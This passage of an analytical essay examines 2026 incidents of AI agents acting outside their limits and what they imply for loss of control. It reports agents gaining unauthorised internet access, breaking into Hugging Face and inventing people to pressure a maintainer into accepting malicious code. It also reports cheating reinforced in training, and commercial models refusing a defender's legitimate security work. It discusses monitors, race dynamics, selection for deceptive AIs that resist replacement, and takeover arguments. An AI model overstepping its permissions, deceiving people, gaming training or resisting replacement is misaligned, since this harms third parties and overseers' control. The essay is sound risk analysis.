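OpenAI was slow to notice what its agents were doing. Its report, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), dates the first unauthorised internet access to 26 May. Some staff saw signs of trouble late that month, but the people who handled a related outage in early July did not know what those signs meant. The attack on Hugging Face peaked between 11 and 13 July. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face as a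 worried customer on 17 July, three days before it found that its own agents were responsible.

Once people knew, they regained control with ordinary measures. Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials. OpenAI stopped the tests, locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible and delayed its largest training runs. It says the monitoring it now uses would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, though it improved that monitoring already knowing what the agents had done.

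METR's account has limits. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, concentrated on one week of activity, and used AI agents to read most of the records, though they said the agents were often unreliable. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* points out that nobody had asked METR for a full investigation of the causes.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident later that month. It ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer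 refused.

This went on from 25 to 28 July, and AISI stopped it within about an hour of the first alert. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off some of the developers' safeguards, so the agents had not escaped. AISI found no resulting harm, but admitted that in several cases the outcome had depended on somebody being alert.

Anthropic searched 481 million records of its models' work and found four cases in which models reached the open internet during tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a set-up mistake left a connection open. Anthropic judged the models' actions misaligned but narrow, since each case involved a single copy of Claude that kept to its exercise and hid nothing. The mistaken belief that they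 were in a simulation can't fully explain these actions, because Mythos 5 still attacked when Anthropic changed one record to make it clearer that the target was real.

Anthropic has since built a monitor that blocks attempts to break out of a test, ends the task and alerts a person, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The company also searched the records of its recent internal tests of unreleased models. In tests that used its own sandbox, a sealed environment, it found no model that had broken out to reach outside systems. Some models had exploited mistakes in how staff set up the sandbox, but they had not compromised anything outside it.

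### Control as a matter of degree

None of these incidents was a full loss of control, because people could stop all the agents as soon as they noticed them, but for days or weeks nobody noticed. One response is that control always comes in degrees. People lose some control of some machines for some time and then get it back, as they have with computer worms. If that is right, there may never be a moment when control is lost, and a chain of yes-or-no steps is the wrong way to describe losing it.

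This is a fair description of the second and third steps. It fits the fourth less well, because some damage is permanent however gradually it happens. Small losses can also add up. A company that relies on agents for most of its work may be able to switch them off in principle but not in practice.

Thinking in degrees makes small incidents more informative, because they show how quickly people notice. AISI took about three days, and OpenAI took about twelve, counting from when the attack restarted in July. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, instead wrote that, compared with the cheating that models did six months earlier, the Hugging Face attack felt "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. Moody (2026) quotes this in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* but thinks words like "rogue" make software sound human and obscure what went wrong.

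Cotra's figure is a judgement about how much larger, more cooperative, more ambitious and more deceptive the misbehaviour had become, not a probability. The remaining distance could be much harder to cover, since trying to pass a test is far from trying to keep power. But Cotra also warned, in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, that this might be the last warning shot people get.

### One chance or ten

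The 9% calculation treats the future as a single chain of events. Suppose instead that ten builders each have a dangerous machine, and that each builder has a 5% chance of a failure that nobody contains. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten builders avoid one is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The chance of at least one uncontained failure is therefore about 40%, compared with 5% for a single builder.

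This version fits if failures come from each builder's own mistakes, such as forgetting to switch on a monitor. The single chain fits better if everything depends on one fact shared by all builders, such as whether present training methods can produce a machine that stays obedient as it becomes more capable. If a shared cause means that either all ten builders fail or none does, the chance of at least one failure is 5% rather than 40%. If half of each builder's risk comes from a shared cause and half from its own mistakes, the chance is about 25%.

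The incidents of 2026 suggest that much of the risk is shared. METR documented dozens of cases of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. All four cases that Anthropic found in its records came from tests built by the same outside partner. AISI's exercise set off similar behaviour in models from two rival companies.

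That lowers the chance that somebody fails. But if one company's agents escape its control because of a flaw, the other companies will be defending themselves with models that may have the same flaw.

### The leader or a later builder

People might lose control of self-improving AI in two ways. The leading developer might lose control of its most capable machine, as OpenAI briefly did. Or the leader might keep control of its machine, but a less careful company, state or individual might later build a similar one and lose control of it.

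The argument bears mainly on the second route, because however careful the leader is, others will follow, and sooner or later one of them will be careless. OpenAI itself expects many other models, including open-weight ones, to match the abilities of its July agents soon. Judging whether the leader will fail requires knowledge of that company's methods, its staff and the machine itself, and it hardly matters who else might have built the machine.

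But by the time a careless builder succeeds, the leading builder will have had a similar machine for months or years and may have a better one. So the danger depends on whether earlier, safer systems can defend people against later, less safe ones.

Hugging Face's experience is mildly encouraging. It detected the intrusion with the help of AI, then used AI to work through more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours, where people would have needed days. The commercial models it tried first refused because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so it used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that was probably weaker than the ones attacking it. Defenders may not need the best model, but they do need one that will not refuse to help. The encouragement is limited, though, because these agents were trying to pass a test rather than survive a clean-up.

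Defence may be harder outside computing. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, compares computer security with biology. In computer security, attack and defence can both move at the speed of AI. In biology, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines. But a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one person at a time, however good AI becomes at designing it.

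A careful leader has to trade off the risks of the two routes. If it slows down, it has more time to make sure it can control its own machine, but it loses some of its lead over careless developers, and so has less time to prepare defences against them. It would avoid this tradeoff if the followers slowed down too.

### How rivalry adds to the danger

Competition can also make each machine less safe. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of this, in which n teams race to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

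A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, even their own, and that all the teams choose the same s. Each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning in a rival's place is worth s × e. The cost is an extra risk of ε in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at s = µ/(en). The chance of disaster is then

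1 − µ/(en)

or zero if µ is at least en. With µ and e both equal to 1, it is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity brings it down to zero for two teams and 60% for five.

Knowing the rivals' progress raises the chance of disaster in this model, because a team that sees a rival close behind has good reason to hurry. Suppose there are two bitter rivals (e = 1) and µ is 2, so that ability counts for more than cutting corners. If neither team knows any capability, even its own, both take full precautions. If each knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster is 33%, and if each also knows the other's, it is 42%.

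More teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot for winning. Extra teams then make the race safer, because only weak teams cut corners on safety and a weak team rarely wins against many rivals.

These percentages follow from the assumptions and are not forecasts. The result about information also depends on how decisive a small lead is. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that teams relax when they learn they are far apart and race harder when they learn they are close. The second effect outweighs the first only if a small lead nearly guarantees victory. Today's AI companies are only months apart, so if they also believe that the winner takes everything, knowing one another's progress makes the race more dangerous. Outside checks could still be worthwhile, because companies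 can report their progress to auditors and governments without telling one another.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that even the threat of a very large disaster would not scare everybody into waiting if the winner's advantage is big. A player who expects the rival to go ahead anyway faces the disaster either way, so its size doesn't affect the decision. But this reasoning treats the rival's choice as fixed. *Against racing to AGI* stresses that racing makes the other side more likely to race, so a player who holds back may lower the risk for both.

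Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, described a slower process in the 2023 paper *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. Natural selection needs variation, inheritance and differences in how many copies survive, and AI systems can have all three. Companies will keep and copy the systems that do best in competition. Hendrycks fears that these will often be systems that deceive people, gather resources and resist replacement, even if nobody wants those traits. He uses selection to explain what the machines become, rather than which technologies societies adopt, as Dafoe did.

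People have bred dogs for obedience, so selection doesn't have to favour selfishness, but the people selecting have to be able to see the trait they want. OpenAI's investigation describes a case where they couldn't. Nobody at OpenAI had chosen a model that cheats, but complex cheating became more common during one of the training runs behind the July incident. Training then reinforced it, because the process rewarded results and didn't catch how the agents got them.

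### If any builder's success is fatal

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think the last three steps are close to certain. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a superintelligence built by anyone with methods like today's would kill everyone. Developers cannot specify what a machine trained this way will end up pursuing. If it were far more capable than people and its aims differed even somewhat from theirs, it would take what it needed and leave nothing for them. No one would survive the first failure to learn from it.

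If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the builder's caution makes no difference, and no earlier, safer superintelligence will exist to defend anyone. The chance of disaster is then almost the same as the chance that somebody builds the machine. The argument that someone will build it would therefore be a prediction of extinction, but Yudkowsky and Soares reject its conclusion and want an international ban.

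In 2022, Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, published *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, a list of gaps in this kind of reasoning. Three of them are relevant to the chain.

Grace doubts that advanced AI must pursue goals single-mindedly. A system can be useful while tending only loosely towards some results, as people do. The July incident counts somewhat against this view, since hundreds of agents kept at a pointless goal for days and went far outside their task to reach it. But OpenAI also found agents that saw what the others were doing and declined to join.

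She also doubts that small errors in a machine's values would be fatal. Image generators have learned what faces look like without being given rules, and they don't leave out the nose. Perhaps a machine could learn human values about as well. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that knowing what people value is different from acting on it. Anthropic's altered record gives that answer some support, because Mythos 5 still attacked while acknowledging that real harm was more likely.

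Finally, Grace thinks the argument may also apply to large corporations, which can do things no individual can and have different aims from most people, yet haven't taken over the world. This is a good reason to doubt any quick step from "more capable, with different aims" to "everyone dies". But corporations consist of people, who can refuse orders, quit or talk to the police, and no corporation can make a thousand copies of its best employee overnight.

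Grace's points make it hard to justify near-certainty about each step, though they do not show that the danger is small. Even modest doubt about each step greatly lowers the probability that all of them hold. For example, three steps at 80% each multiply to about 51%.

### Whether oversight can keep up

Many predictions of lost control also assume that self-improvement will be very fast. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues that nobody has given good enough reasons to believe this. In one of Bostrom's models, a machine's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad says that claims this extraordinary need extraordinary evidence, and that fast growth often levels off. In 1960 researchers fitted a similar curve to the world's population, and the curve reached infinity in 2026.

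Thorstad's most concrete reason for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty new drugs in the United States in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Computer chips kept improving only because the industry increased research spending enough to offset an eighteen-fold drop in what each unit of research achieved.

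Self-improving AI might avoid this problem, because better AI adds research labour. Chan and colleagues describe the balance with a number, r, and progress accelerates only if r is above 1. They cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed that high after AI had taken over all the research, and nothing else slowed it, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

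This partly meets Thorstad's request for evidence. But Chan and colleagues say that the data are limited, that AI does not yet help enough to set off the acceleration, and that it is unclear whether a shortage of computing power for experiments would stop it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found in a July 2025 workshop that some participants expected automated research to weaken human control, while others saw it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

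People could lose control without an explosion, since the agents of July 2026 misbehaved while people still directed the research. Speed matters because it leaves less time for the third step. Chan and colleagues worry that as people do less of the research, they will lose the chance to spot problems and the skill to fix them. A flawed system might also pass its flaws on to its successors. AI could help check other AI systems and might speed up safety research, but nobody yet knows how to do such checking reliably.

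OpenAI took about eight weeks after its agents first used the internet without authorisation to understand what they had done. If AI were advancing ten times as fast as it is today, it would make as much progress in those eight weeks as it now makes in a year and a half.
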